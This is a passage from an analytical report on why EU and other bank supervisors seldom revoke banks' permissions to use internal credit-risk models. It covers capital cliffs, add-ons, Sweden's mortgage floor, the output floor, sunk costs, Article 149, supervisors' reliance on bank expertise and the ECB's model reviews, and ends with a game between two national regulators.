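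A large cliff may also be a sign of a very bad model. If the modelled weight is low because the bank has badly underestimated its risks, the harm from tolerating the model is also large. If that harm rises from 4 to 7 in the game, the supervisor revokes even when the cliff is 10. The cliff gives the most protection to a moderately faulty model when the standardised weight is much too high, because the supervisor can then correct a small error only by imposing a large one. The size of a cliff doesn't show whether the standardised approach is too harsh or the models are too lenient. GlobalCapital pointed out that CYBG's gain could mean either.

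In a review of the research, Dzezulskis and colleagues report that an increase in capital requirements reduces lending much less when banks are profitable than when they are under stress. Increases in buffers since the pandemic had only a modest effect on credit because banks had capital to spare. Results vary widely between studies, and the buffer increases were small and announced in advance, unlike a revocation. Still, a bank with the EBA's average capital ratio of 16.3% and a requirement of 11.2% could absorb a 45% rise in its risk-weighted assets before falling short, which is enough to cover a jump the size of CYBG's.

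Scope Ratings, a European rating agency, examined the effect of applying the output floor and the new standardised weights overnight. In its sample, only Deutsche Bank and Nordea would miss their CET1 requirements, and it expected both to make up the shortfall very quickly in normal conditions. This suggests that not every sharp rise in requirements would be a disaster. But the floor leaves banks with part of their discount, and Scope's analysis does not cover the loss of confidence that might follow a revocation.

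The jump in required capital is therefore a plausible obstacle to withdrawing a permission when a bank is thinly capitalised or the economy is in recession, but a weak excuse for leaving it in place at a well-capitalised bank in a good year. If the jump explains why permissions last, we would expect them to end more readily where it is small, as it was for large American banks.

### Narrowing the gap

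The jump in required capital comes from the gap between the standardised risk weights and those produced by a bank's own models, and regulators can influence both. They can lower the standardised weights, as the PRA proposed in 2017 for some small British banks, partly to help them compete. More often they have raised the requirements of banks that use models. A bank that already holds more capital would face a smaller increase if it lost its permission, so this should make the threat of revocation more credible. But the extra capital also reduces the harm from leaving a faulty model in place, which gives the supervisor less reason to revoke.

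### Capital add-ons

When an ECB inspection finds that a model understates risk and the bank has not allowed for the weakness, the ECB can attach a "limitation" to the permission, which raises the bank's capital requirement until it fixes the model. Dzezulskis and colleagues count roughly 75 to 100 model investigations a year since 2022. About 21% of investigation decisions from January 2021 to September 2025 carried limitations that cut the bank's CET1 ratio by more than 0.1 percentage points. The figures exclude decisions from the ECB's large review of models between 2017 and 2021.

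An add-on of this kind is a believable threat because it is small, the supervisor can choose its size, and the bank can keep its model. In the game, however, it undermines the threat of revocation. Suppose an add-on covers three quarters of the harm from a faulty model, reducing *h* from 4 to 1. The supervisor would then revoke only if the cliff were smaller than 1.7, but the bank would repair its model to avoid revocation only if the cliff were larger than 2. No cliff meets both conditions, so the threat of revocation can't get the bank to repair its model.

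A bank might still repair its model to remove the add-on, but the evidence suggests that doing so frees little capital. Since 2020, minor model changes aimed at removing a limitation have lowered the bank's CET1 ratio by about 0.02 percentage points on average. Only 2% of them raised it by more than 0.1 points. Dzezulskis and colleagues take this as evidence that the limitations were about the right size, since the repaired models required about as much capital as the faulty models plus the add-on. This is good for the banks' safety, but it also means that most of these banks saved no capital by making the repair. The figures cover only banks that made a repair, so they can't be used to estimate how many others were content to keep holding the extra capital.

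Add-ons gave supervisors a penalty they could use without withdrawing the permission, which made it easier to leave the permission in place. If the add-on covers the whole shortfall, the public loses little when the permission survives. But if the supervisor underestimates the fault, the bank keeps part of its unjustified discount, and the supervisor is less likely to look again because she believes she has dealt with the problem.

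### Sweden's floor on mortgage weights

Sweden dealt with low modelled risk weights by setting a minimum for all banks with IRB permission. In 2013 Finansinspektionen, the Swedish financial supervisor, introduced a 15% floor for Swedish mortgages through its bank-by-bank supervisory reviews. At the end of 2018 it applied a 25% floor under Article 458 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, which lets countries adopt stricter rules against risks to their financial systems. Finansinspektionen's *FI notifies the EU regarding the extension of the existing risk-weight floor* sets out a further two-year extension from 31 December 2025.

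The floor applies to the average weight of a bank's Swedish mortgages, not to each loan. Finansinspektionen explained to EU authorities that if the model produces an average below 25%, the bank has to add the difference to its risk-weighted assets, which raises its minimum requirement. With a 25% floor, the bank in the worked example has a capital ratio of 10.0%, and losing the permission would increase its risk-weighted assets by 40% instead of 124%.

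The remaining jump in required capital could be smaller still, or even become a drop. The floor applies only to banks with IRB permission, so a bank whose mortgages would have an average risk weight below 25% under the standardised approach would need less capital if it lost its permission. The supervisor could revoke the permission without harming the bank, but threatening to do so would give her no leverage.

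Finansinspektionen's *FI extends the risk-weight floors for Swedish mortgages and commercial real estate* justifies the floor by high house prices and household debt, not by faults in particular models. Sweden did not design it to make revocation easier. The ESRB, the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, judged the extension justified and proportionate in 2025. The EBA did not object either, but RegAlert's *Opinion of the EBA on measures in accordance with Article 458* (2025) reports that the EBA asked Sweden to reassess the floor in light of ongoing reviews of internal models and the coming output floor.

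The Swedish measure corrects the effect of an optimistic model on required capital but leaves the bank's permission to use the model in place. A bank whose model produces an average risk weight of 20% gains nothing by lowering it to 10%, because the floor sets the same requirement either way. For the same reason, its supervisor gains little by revoking the permission over such a change. Finansinspektionen also has to renew the floor every two years and notify the EU authorities, while the permission continues unless a supervisor acts to end it.

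### The EU floor's phase-in

The output floor limits the cliff for every bank. Because the floor is a share of the standardised total, the most a bank's risk-weighted assets can rise by if it loses all its permissions is 1 divided by that share, minus 1. The limit tightens as the EU phases the floor in:

| Year | Output floor | Largest possible rise in risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 50% | 100% |
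| 2026 | 55% | 82% |
| 2027 | 60% | 67% |
| 2028 | 65% | 54% |
| 2029 | 70% | 43% |
| 2030 | 72.5% | 38% |

Until the end of 2032, the jump can be larger than this. EU law lets banks use reduced weights for some mortgages, and for companies without credit ratings, when they calculate the floor. A bank that lost its permissions would have to use the full standardised weights instead.

A slow phase-in avoids much of the damage that a revocation would do. Every bank follows the same published timetable, so a higher requirement doesn't suggest that any one bank is in trouble, and banks can build up capital from profits. The EBA projects no shortfalls before 2030, when they would total €425 million. By the time the floor is fully in force, a bank with the projected average ratio of 15.3% and a requirement of 11.2% could absorb a 37% rise in required capital, almost the largest rise possible. An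 average bank could then lose every permission and still come close to meeting its requirement. The banks at the floor would face the largest rise, though, and some of them may have less capital to spare.

So the floor could make the threat of revoking all of a bank's permissions more credible. But supervisors grant permissions for particular sets of exposures, and the floor can remove the effect of threatening to revoke just one. Suppose the bank in the worked example has two separate permissions, each covering half its mortgages. Its modelled total is €15.6 billion, so it has to use the floor of €25.4 billion. If the supervisor revokes one permission, the modelled total rises to €25.3 billion, which is still just below the floor, so the bank's requirement does not change. The supervisor can revoke that permission without harming anyone, but the prospect gives the bank no reason to repair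 its model. To give it a reason, the supervisor would have to threaten to revoke both.

The long timetable also gives banks and governments time to renegotiate the floor. In *Competitiveness of the Banking Sector and the Single Market in Banking* (2026), the European Commission promises proposals on the floor and on the temporary reliefs for mortgages and unrated companies. Vasques (2026) reports that the Commission is preparing its banking reforms for the first quarter of 2027. *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026) finds that, of the options it compares, making the reliefs permanent would cut requirements the most by 2033. Dzezulskis and colleagues estimate that the reliefs reduce the CET1 capital that ECB-supervised banks need by €24.9 billion. If the reliefs became permanent, banks would keep that saving only while they kept their permissions, so the jump in required capital when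 a permission is lost would stay larger than the 72.5% floor implies.

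## Money already spent on models and the rules on leaving them

Large banks spent years, and often tens of millions of euros, on the models behind their permissions. Revoking a permission seems to waste that investment, which might help explain why permissions last. But "investment" covers three costs, and only two are good reasons to keep a model.

### Sunk, switching and specific costs

A sunk cost is money already spent that nobody can recover. A switching cost is the expense of changing methods, such as the expense of rewriting reporting systems and retraining staff. A specific asset has only one use. If a rating system is useful only for calculating capital, a bank that loses permission to use it also loses whatever the system would still have earned.

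Suppose a bank spent €100 million building a mortgage model. The model costs €10 million a year to maintain and will last another ten years. Moving the mortgages to the standardised approach would cost €10 million. Ignoring interest, the bank's choice depends on how much the permission saves it each year:

| Yearly saving (€ million) | Result of keeping the model for ten years (€ million) | Result of leaving (€ million) | Best choice |
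|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | +50 | −10 | Keep |
| 9.5 | −5 | −10 | Keep |
| 8 | −20 | −10 | Leave |

The table omits the €100 million because the bank cannot recover it in any row. In the top row, the model is a valuable specific asset. In the middle row, it now saves less than its upkeep costs, but the switching cost stops the bank from leaving. A newcomer would not build the model even with a yearly saving of €15 million, because it would spend €100 million to gain €50 million. A bank can therefore sensibly keep a permission that it would not apply for today.

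Unlike the bank, a supervisor should count the saving from a lower capital requirement as a public benefit only if the lower requirement is justified. She should also count the switching cost and any loss of useful information about risk.

### What a bank builds

Bank staff build rating systems, each covering one type of borrower or loan, from years of records on which borrowers defaulted and how much the bank recovered from them. In its guide to internal models, the ECB (2026) expects a credit risk control unit, independent of the staff who make the loans, to look after the models. A validation team tests whether the models rank borrowers correctly and whether their estimates are at the right level, and the bank must review those estimates at least once a year.

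The use test requires a bank to rely on its own risk estimates in running its business. When a loan officer rates a company, the rating therefore affects both the decision to lend and the capital the bank must hold. This makes a model harder to replace, because a new one changes lending decisions as well as capital.

But the use test also makes the model a less specific asset. If a bank really relies on its ratings to choose borrowers, the ratings will still be useful for that after the permission ends. The bank could move to the standardised approach for its capital requirement without changing its lending process.

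### What the models cost

Estimates of Basel II's cost made before it took effect came largely from firms with something to sell. *Basel II costs rising, says survey*, on Risk.net, reports a survey sponsored by the consultancy Accenture that put the cost for British banks at £2.5 billion. The survey covered executives at 63 of the largest banks in North America and Europe, according to Global Custodian's *Most Banks Expect Basel II Will Cost Them $50 Million Each*. Most of the European banks expected to spend more than €50 million each, and one British bank expected to spend more than €200 million. The market research firm Forrester estimated €115 million for a large European bank. Euromoney's *Basle II prompts strategic rethinks* gives a worldwide figure of about $25 billion, or 0.05% of banks' assets.

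These were forecasts, and the banks were unsure of them. Finextra's *Banks wary of Basel II costs* reports a 2004 survey of 97 of the world's 200 largest banks, in which 31% of the executives in charge did not know the total cost of their Basel II programme. The forecasts also covered more than credit-risk models. In the Accenture survey, 12% of the money was for managing operational risk. More than half the European banks saw an overlap with new accounting standards, and 65% with Sarbanes-Oxley, an American law on company accounts. Some of the spending therefore bought systems that banks needed anyway.

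Even the higher cost estimates are small compared with the benefit. The German banks in Behn and colleagues' study needed roughly €1 less capital for every €100 they lent under the IRB approach. On €100 billion of loans, that is €1 billion. If capital costs a bank five percentage points a year more than debt (an assumption for illustration), the permission saves €50 million a year. The bank would recover Forrester's €115 million in under two and a half years, not counting upkeep. If half the difference in capital came from safer loans rather than the permission, it would take less than five years.

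Most public evidence on the cost of repairing models since then concerns staff and time. *Exploring internal ratings based models* (2026), a survey of nine banks and building societies by the advisory firm Grant Thornton, found that firms had between 3 and 75 full-time staff developing models, 2 to 50 monitoring them and 1 to 50 validating them. At an assumed £100,000 per person, the largest development team would cost £7.5 million a year. Of the firms with approved models, 78% needed more than 18 months to develop a model and get it approved.

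In *Severity over quantity*, Beyer and Kund examined 267 inspections between 2014 and 2020 that ended in capital add-ons. The add-ons totalled tens of billions of euros, which the banks had to hold as capital rather than spend. The most serious faults were mainly in how banks handled their data. Money spent repairing those faults is less likely to be wasted if a permission ends, because banks also need reliable loan records for other purposes.

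### Claims of fairness and reliance

A sunk cost can still influence politics. A bank can argue that it built its models because regulators wanted it to, and that changing the rules afterwards is unfair. This is partly true. American regulators required banks with significant market risk to model it, and the ECB's *Supervision of internal models evolves with regulatory developments* (2025) acknowledges that earlier changes to EU law encouraged banks to model more of their loans. A bank can also argue that if regulators abandon one scheme without warning, banks will be slower to invest in the next.

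Both versions justify giving banks notice, and perhaps a transition period, but not letting them keep a permission indefinitely. A bank that has used its models since 2007 has probably recovered their original cost several times over, which weakens any claim to compensation.

Banks' lobbyists talk more about future costs than past ones. In February 2026 the EBA published ideas for simplifying the credit-risk rules without abolishing the models. The European Banking Federation's *EBF Response to the EBA Discussion Paper* (2026) asked for a "stability-first approach", warning that merging existing guidance could force banks to redevelop approved models and have them validated again. The German Banking Industry Committee's *Comments Discussion paper on Simplification and assessment of the credit risk framework* (2026) opposed deadlines, so that each bank could adapt when it next updated its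 models. It called this "a form of grandfathering". These complaints about switching costs have some merit, but if banks can resist a simplification on these grounds, they can resist a withdrawal of the models more strongly.

### Article 149

A bank that wants to give up a permission needs its supervisor's agreement. Article 149 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, headed *Conditions to revert to the use of less sophisticated approaches*, requires the bank to show that:

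- it is not proposing the change in order to reduce its capital requirement;
- the change is necessary, given the nature and complexity of its exposures of that type;
- the change would not materially harm its solvency or its ability to manage risk.

The rule stops banks from picking whichever method gives the lower risk weight for each portfolio. Suppose a bank has two portfolios of €50 billion each. Its models give risk weights of 20% and 100%, and the standardised weights are 40% and 80%. Either method produces risk-weighted assets of €60 billion if the bank applies it to both portfolios. If the bank could choose separately for each, it would model the first, standardise the second and report €50 billion, with no change in its risk.

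The same rule also keeps banks in the system. The mortgage bank in the earlier example would have a capital shortfall of €1.42 billion if it left, so it would struggle to show that its solvency was safe. If repairs and add-ons had instead pushed its modelled weight up to 40%, above the standardised 35%, leaving would reduce its capital requirement by an eighth, and the supervisor would suspect that this was the motive. A bank whose modelled weight is slightly below the standardised one has the easiest case for leaving, but even that bank must show that the change is necessary.

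Under the ECB's guide, a bank asking to leave the IRB approach should document what has changed since it received its permission and consider whether a simpler version of the approach would do. It should also compare its capital requirements before and after leaving, counting any add-on in the "before" figure. An add-on can therefore give a bank a reason to leave while making its request look like an attempt to save capital. The ECB can still approve a request that lowers the requirement, but if the reduction is more than negligible, the bank must provide convincing evidence that the reduction is not its aim.

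Article 149 restricts banks, not supervisors. But it makes the fact that a permission lasts weaker evidence of what the bank wants, since some permissions may last only because the bank could not meet the conditions for giving them up.

### An easier way out

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1623* (2024) has since temporarily loosened the rule, letting banks that already had permissions return to simpler approaches between July 2024 and July 2027. A bank gives six months' notice and may go ahead unless the supervisor objects within three months. It does not have to prove that the change is necessary. The supervisor can object to regulatory arbitrage, but a lower capital requirement alone does not establish that. The regulation also ended the expectation that a bank with one IRB permission would extend the approach to nearly all its lending.

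The ECB reports that by August 2025 at least 15% of banks using the IRB approach had asked to use this route, and another 25% were discussing it with their supervisors. Some wanted only to move to the simpler version, in which the bank estimates the probability of default and the regulator supplies the other inputs.

Banks had begun dropping models before the easier route opened. From the end of 2022 to the end of 2024, the number of rating systems fell by 18%, and by about 30% for smaller portfolios, while the share of exposures covered by models fell by only 3.3%. The ECB had encouraged banks to drop models, and in 2024 it added advice on Article 149 to its guide to help them simplify (ECB, 2024). It later urged banks again to switch away from models that cover a small portfolio, lack data or cost too much to maintain (ECB, 2026).

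This pattern counts against sunk costs as an explanation. Banks had also paid to build models for small portfolios, yet they gave many of them up. The capital a model saves grows with the amount of lending it covers, while the cost of the model may not. Grant Thornton found no clear link between a firm's size and the number of people working on its models. The banks kept the models that saved them the most capital, as one would expect if they were deciding by future costs and savings.

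The output floor has also made it cheaper to switch away from models. The EBA's *Simplification and assessment of the credit risk framework* (2026) points out that the floor requires both modelled and standardised calculations, so a bank that loses a permission already has the replacement figures. Running both systems also makes keeping models more expensive, which gives banks another reason to drop the least valuable ones.

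### Would withdrawal destroy risk management?

Defenders of the models argue that the prospect of lower capital requirements encourages good risk management, and that without it banks would invest less in their models and understand their borrowers less well. Mondaq's *Is Basel Driving Banks Down A One-Way Street?* made this argument in 2016, when the Basel Committee was proposing to restrict modelling. EU lawmakers partly accept it, warning in the preamble to the 2024 regulation that excessive minimum inputs might discourage banks from adopting the IRB approach "and the associated risk management standards".

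Some evidence supports them. In Grant Thornton's survey of nine firms, 44% called their models important to strategic decisions but used them primarily to comply with regulation, and only two firms regarded them as a key driver of strategy. Models like these could well deteriorate once they no longer affected capital. Beyer and Kund also cite research by Bruno and colleagues (2023), which found that banks that relied more on the IRB approach were less opaque because of better data and disclosure.

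The best evidence on the other side comes from the banks' own representatives. The German Banking Industry Committee told the EBA that simpler capital rules might save little work, because banks also use their risk estimates for IFRS 9, the accounting standard that makes them set money aside for expected loan losses, and for Pillar 2, under which they assess their own capital needs and supervisors review the results. "Key methodological components would still need to be maintained", the Committee wrote. It was arguing against costly changes, not for withdrawal, but if banks would have to maintain the models for those uses after a simplification, they would also have to maintain much of them after a withdrawal.

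The German loan data also support this. The banks' estimates were closer to actual default rates where they did not yet affect capital, so an estimate can evidently be realistic without affecting capital. The comparison is imperfect, though, because these banks were waiting for supervisors to approve their remaining portfolios, which gave them a reason to maintain their models. A better test would be to check whether banks that have permanently stopped using models to set capital, including those that did so for market risk, still maintain the models and act on the results.

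The use test also poses a problem for the defenders. To hold a permission, a bank must show that its ratings play an essential part in its lending. If they do, withdrawing the permission would not destroy them. If the bank would drop them as soon as they stopped reducing its capital requirement, they were probably less essential than it claimed.

A smaller loss is more plausible. A bank might keep its ratings but employ fewer validators, document less and update its estimates less often. Its supervisor would no longer inspect the model against the IRB standards. Regulators could guard against this by requiring large banks to maintain and validate internal ratings while using the standardised approach to set their capital requirements.

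## Supervisors' reliance on the expertise of the banks they supervise

When a supervisor doubts a bank's internal model, she has to assess the bank's design using records the bank collected. She may depend on the bank for data, modelling skill, or her idea of what a good model looks like. Each kind of dependence gives her a different reason not to withdraw the bank's permission to use the model.

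### Data, skill and standards

Banks hold the records of defaults and of how much money they recovered, but even they have few records for some loans. Large companies and financial institutions seldom default, so supervisors call loans to them low-default portfolios. Suppose a bank lends to 200 large companies and reports a probability of default (PD) of 0.1%, when the true figure is 0.2%. Over five years, the reported PD implies about one default and the true PD about two. A supervisor who wants to keep the chance of rejecting a correct estimate below 5% has to see at least four defaults before she objects. If defaults are independent, there is only a 14% chance of that many in five years, so she will usually miss the error. In reality, defaults cluster in recessions, which makes the test even weaker.

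If twenty such banks made the same mistake, a similar test on their pooled records would detect it about 97% of the time, but would still not prove any one bank's model wrong.

Even with good data, a supervisor needs people who can analyze a bank's model in detail and rebuild it. Without them, it can question the bank's estimate but can't offer a better one. The political scientist Ranjit Lall argues in *Timing as a source of regulatory influence* that few people know enough to write international financial rules, and that most of them learned it in top positions at the largest financial firms. Regulators therefore recruit from those firms and rely on their senior experts.

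Supervisors' dependence on banks' standards is harder to notice. If supervisors learn what sound practice is by watching leading banks, they can approve a flawed model because it resembles other banks' models, which share the flaw. Comparing banks does not reveal the problem, since none of them stands out. Regulators who used to work at banks may also keep the industry's outlook. Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues (2022), in *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation*, used leaked records of regulators' positions in the Basel negotiations and found that those who had worked at large banks were the most inclined to side with large banks. Shared training could explain this just as well as loyalty.

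Formally, the bank has to demonstrate that it meets the standards, so a supervisor's ignorance should count against the bank. But revoking permission over missing evidence is harder to defend than revoking it over a proven error, especially if the bank's capital requirement would rise sharply as a result. A skilled bank can also usually supply more evidence when the supervisor asks for it, which prolongs the argument while the bank keeps its permission.

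### The dispute over Basel II

Reliance on banks may also help explain how internal models got into the credit-risk rules. Lall (2012), in *From failure to failure*, argues that large international banks obtained the Basel II rules they wanted because they reached the negotiations first. He reconstructs events from Basel Committee documents, press releases and interviews, and compares the Committee's first proposals with what the industry requested and what the Committee adopted:

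| Subject | First proposal | Industry's request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | Use ratings from outside agencies | Recognise large banks' internal models | Large banks may use internal ratings |
| Credit derivatives (contracts that insure against default) | A specific capital charge | Abolish the charge | Committee dropped it in 2001 |
| AAA-rated securities backed by pools of loans | Risk weight of 20% | Lower weights | 7% for banks using the advanced IRB approach |

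The main lobby was the Institute of International Finance (IIF), which represents large banks. It began pressing for internal ratings in November 1997, ten months before the Committee announced that it would revise Basel I. The Committee's first consultation paper, in 1999, included only a few paragraphs on the idea. By mid-2000 every Committee member supported it, and the working group on credit risk had begun informal work with the IIF. Smaller banks objected in 2001, when the second draft appeared. An executive at an American association of community banks recalled that by then the modelling approach was "already set in stone".

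Lall argues that discarding internal ratings had become too costly by that point, because regulators were under pressure to finish and banks had already spent heavily on new systems. He gives no estimate of those costs. In a later article, he adds that regulators who have drafted hundreds of pages are reluctant to start again, and that voters cannot punish the Committee's members for a bad rule. This is Pierson's account of rising exit costs applied to a proposal, years before any bank had permission to use IRB.

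Some of Lall's evidence suggests that regulators did not simply lack expertise. In September 1998 economists at the Bank of England presented a study that found "significant hurdles" to using internal ratings, and two Federal Reserve economists found that large American banks' rating systems were less advanced than people had assumed. Regulators had staff who could see the problems, but they adopted the approach anyway. In the 2012 article Lall puts more weight on personal ties, such as the friendship between the IIF's managing director and the Committee's chairman during most of the negotiations. The remedy depends on the cause, since rules on lobbying might weaken personal ties, but only hiring and training would reduce regulators' dependence on banks' expertise.

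Kevin Young disputes how much the banks gained from their access. In *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation*, Young (2010) studied lobbying campaigns aimed at the Committee and at regulators in Canada, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States. He reconstructed events, analysed them statistically and looked for combinations of conditions that led to success. He found important cases of influence, but no single condition was enough to produce it, and conflict between businesses strongly affected whether a campaign succeeded. In *Transnational regulatory capture*, Young (2012) concludes from archives and interviews with participants that lobbyists had unprecedented access but could not always turn it into influence, and that their influence sometimes made the rules stricter.

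Lall and Young both accept that large banks had privileged access and won some important points, but they disagree about whether access and an early start were enough. They disagree partly because they chose different cases. Lall concentrates on provisions that ended up suiting large banks, so he cannot show how often those banks failed. Young compares successful and unsuccessful campaigns, which is a better way to find out what makes lobbying work. The comparison is a weaker guide to how much the banks gained, because one victory on internal ratings could be worth more than many defeats on details.

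Goldbach counted the positions that internationally active banks took on Basel II and found that the final agreement reflected 17 and went against 26, a success rate of 40%. The rate was 50% for American regulators and 62% for the Basel Committee itself. By this count, the banks did not dictate the agreement, but the count gives internal ratings no more weight than any other item.

The banks seem to have won the right to assess their own risk, but not on all the terms they wanted, since the Committee wrote the credit-risk formula itself and had kept its multiplier for market risk. This supports Young's view of the negotiations. But the right itself matters more for entrenchment than the terms do, because once banks supply the estimates, supervisors need the banks' data and skill comparable to the banks' own to check them.

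Research on later lobbying is similarly divided. Igan and Lambert (2019), in *Bank Lobbying*, a review for the International Monetary Fund, judge the evidence consistent with regulatory capture. Commain (2022) finds that lobbying over the post-crisis reforms failed where the circumstances did not favour it. Those reforms also count against Lall's claim that early decisions are nearly impossible to reverse. Lall reports that in 2010 associations of credit unions and community banks asked the Committee to rely less on internal ratings, almost a year after it had decided to keep them. The request came too late for that round, but in 2017 the Committee withdrew some modelling rights and added the output floor.

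### The ECB's review of internal models

The best evidence that a supervisor can overcome its dependence on banks comes from the euro area. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) describes a project that began in 2016 to check whether banks' approved models met the legal requirements and to make national supervisors judge those models the same way. Between 2017 and 2019, inspectors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, which held more than 85% of the assets of all the banks the ECB supervises directly.

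The inspectors examined nearly all the models for market risk and for the risk that a trading partner defaults. They couldn't examine every credit-risk model, because there were too many, so the ECB chose the largest and most doubtful, which covered 66% of the relevant lending. Every team used the same data requests and inspection methods. Experts from the ECB and national authorities then compared the reports, so that similar faults led to similar findings at different banks.

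The teams recorded more than 5,800 faults and rated about 30% of them as severe. Among investigations of models for households and smaller businesses, 67% of those that covered estimates of the probability of default (PD) found at least one severe fault in them. For loss given default (LGD), the figure was 95%. The total overstates how badly the banks behaved, because some faults arose from unclear guidance or from national supervisors' earlier readings of the law.

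The ECB followed up with 253 decisions, some still in preparation when it published the report. Of these, 74% limited how the bank could use its model. The ECB estimated that the limitations, together with model changes approved during the investigations, would increase risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12% of the total for the models it had examined. At the average requirement of 11.2% cited earlier, the increase would require about €31 billion more capital. The average bank's capital ratio fell by 0.71 percentage points.

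These results suggest that a supervisor can challenge a bank's estimate without producing her own. Inspectors can find a missing year of data or a miscalculated default rate, and the ECB can then impose a capital add-on. The ECB had enough skilled people to do this across a whole banking system.

It made less progress on data. The inspectors checked the quality of the records, but these were still the banks' own, and some banks had too few. In 96% of investigations of low-default portfolios, inspectors found at least one severe fault in the PD or LGD estimates. Some banks had not based LGD on their actual losses or on representative data.

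The ECB responded by limiting the use of many of these models. The Basel Committee went further and ended banks' own LGD estimates for some low-default portfolios. According to Risk.net's *Banks reject Basel’s IRB data shortage claim*, industry lobbyists had argued that there were enough data on many large companies and financial institutions. The Committee could argue that nobody had the data to make a reliable estimate, without having to prove any one bank's estimate wrong. Scarce data can therefore help one bank keep its permission while strengthening the case for ending that kind of permission for all banks.

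The result for standards was mixed. The ECB published a guide on how it interprets the law, so banks' customs were no longer the only reference point. It was more likely to order a change where the law prescribed a method, as it does for calculating default rates. It often asked banks to better document, analyse or justify their approach where the law left the method to them. A bank can comply with such an order by defending the same model more persuasively.

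### Whether the review gave the ECB a stake in the models

The ECB concluded that banks could continue to use their internal models. That conclusion may be right, but it gives the ECB more to lose if the models fail. Revoking permission later could suggest that its inspectors had missed something. The ECB has also invested in staff, a guide and inspection methods that would lose much of their value if banks stopped using internal models.

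The ECB's framing of the review also favoured keeping the models. One stated aim was to "confirm the adequacy and appropriateness" of models that supervisors had already approved. The inspectors tested each model against the IRB rules, which could not establish whether the standardised approach would serve the public better. The ECB left out operational-risk models because the Basel Committee already intended to abolish them, so the review did not test the ECB's willingness to withdraw a whole class of model.

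There is also evidence that the ECB does not want to protect the models. It published thousands of faults in them and imposed limitations in three quarters of its decisions, which a supervisor anxious to defend them would be unlikely to do. It has since encouraged banks to give up models for small portfolios, and many have done so. The review probably gave the ECB more of a stake in the large models it had repaired than in modelling in general.

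If the ECB acts more slowly on a fault in a model it has inspected and repaired than on a similar fault in one it never reviewed, it may be protecting its earlier judgement. The comparison would have to account for portfolio size, because the review concentrated on large portfolios, where revoking a model's approval would do more damage.

### Faster approval from October 2026

On 30 March 2026, the ECB announced that it would rely more on banks' own checks. Before this change, a bank that wanted to materially change a credit-risk model had to wait for approval, often after an on-site investigation, and run the old and new models side by side. From 1 October 2026, it can start using the new model shortly after submitting a complete application. The bank's internal control function, which reviews models independently of the staff who build them, must first credibly confirm that the model complies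 with the rules.

The ECB justified the change partly by saying that confidence in banks' models had grown since its review. It kept two safeguards. It can still make a bank wait for an investigation in sensitive cases, and the new risk weights cannot fall below 98% of the current ones until it has inspected the model. If a new model would reduce the risk-weighted mortgages of the bank with €15.6 billion to €12 billion, the figure could fall only to €15.3 billion before an inspection. At a requirement of 11.2%, the bank would at first need about €35 million less capital, instead of about €400 million less.

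The EBA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards On amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026), published on the same day, would reduce the number of model changes that need approval. The draft has been sent to the European Commission for endorsement. Banks would still need approval to redesign a model completely, to fundamentally change how they measure risk, or to make certain changes to how they define default. Most other changes would need approval only if they reduced risk-weighted assets by more than a set amount. For the rest, banks would either give two months' notice, during which the supervisor could object, or report the change afterwards.

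The efficiency case for spending less supervisory time on banks' requests is strong. The ECB carried out 74 on-site investigations of models in 2025. Banks' requests triggered more than 90% of them, so the ECB chose at most seven itself. The EBA acknowledges that these requests were driving supervisors' agendas and leaving them less time to pursue their own concerns. Banks told the EBA that some approvals had taken several years. Many requests were for repairs that supervisors had demanded, so the delays kept faulty models in use for longer. Supervisors who spend less time on requests can look for models that give unusually low risk weights, which banks have little reason to report.

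The EBA also concedes that fewer approvals mean "a higher risk tolerance" among supervisors. But it rejected industry groups' request to make the effect on risk-weighted assets the main trigger for approval. It estimated that relying on that effect alone would have cut the number of material changes by about 70%, which it considered too large a reduction.

The main worry is that supervisors will depend on the people whose work they are supposed to check. In its 2021 report, the ECB called on banks to strengthen their validation functions further, and by 2026 it judged that these functions had improved substantially. The consulting firm KPMG expects control functions to need enough skilled staff for a substantive review, since a formal statement will probably not satisfy the ECB. But these staff are still the bank's employees, and the bank saves money if they approve a model quickly.

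The EBA's draft would also relax control over the checks on banks' models. A bank that dropped a test of its model's accuracy, or lowered the pass mark, would have to notify its supervisor but would not normally need approval. A bank that changed which loans count as defaulted would compare the number of reclassified loans with the number of existing defaults. It would need approval if the change was significant, but it would set the threshold for "significant" itself.

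The ECB's 98% floor guards against a sudden drop in risk weights, but its benchmark is the bank's existing model. If the mortgages in the example should have a risk weight of 25% and the old model gives 15.6%, a new model that also gives 15.6% meets the floor. Small reductions could also add up. If the ECB allowed five successive changes without inspections and measured each floor from the previous result, risk weights could fall by almost 10%.

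Whether the reform makes the ECB rely more on banks' expertise depends on how the ECB uses the time it saves. If it keeps its inspectors and has them investigate many more than seven models a year on its own initiative, it will learn more about the models banks would prefer it to leave alone. If it cuts inspectors instead, it will lose the skill that made the earlier review possible, and with it much of its ability to show that a bank's control function was wrong.

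## Governments' defence of their own banks

The burdens described so far fall mainly on one bank, its borrowers and its supervisor. But governments decide whether the law allows permissions at all, and they compare their own banks with foreign ones. A national champion is a firm whose success a government treats as a national interest. In banking, national-champion politics means choosing rules based on how the country's own banks will fare against foreign rivals.

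Governments do defend their own banks against foreign takeovers. When the Italian bank UniCredit built up a stake in Commerzbank in 2024, the German government openly opposed a takeover. In its Communication of 17 July 2026, the European Commission complains that unjustified national interventions too often stop EU banks from merging.

Internal models suit such a government because it can lower its banks' capital requirements without openly breaking the Basel standard, as it would by cutting the 8% minimum. If it tolerates optimistic models, the 8% minimum stays in place, but its banks hold less capital against the same loans.

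### Two countries, two choices

Suppose that countries A and B each choose to be strict or lenient about banks' models, and that their banks compete for the same business. The values are invented:

- If only one country is lenient, its banks win business worth 3 from the other country's banks. If both choose the same policy, no business moves.
- Leniency makes a banking crisis more likely. The expected cost of one country's leniency is 1 at home and 2 in the other country.

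Each cell gives A's result first, then B's:

| | B is strict | B is lenient |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | 0, 0 | −5, 2 |
| A is lenient | 2, −5 | −3, −3 |

By being lenient instead of strict, A gets 2 instead of 0 if B is strict, and −3 instead of −5 if B is lenient. Each therefore does better by being lenient whatever the other does. Both end up with −3, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both were strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

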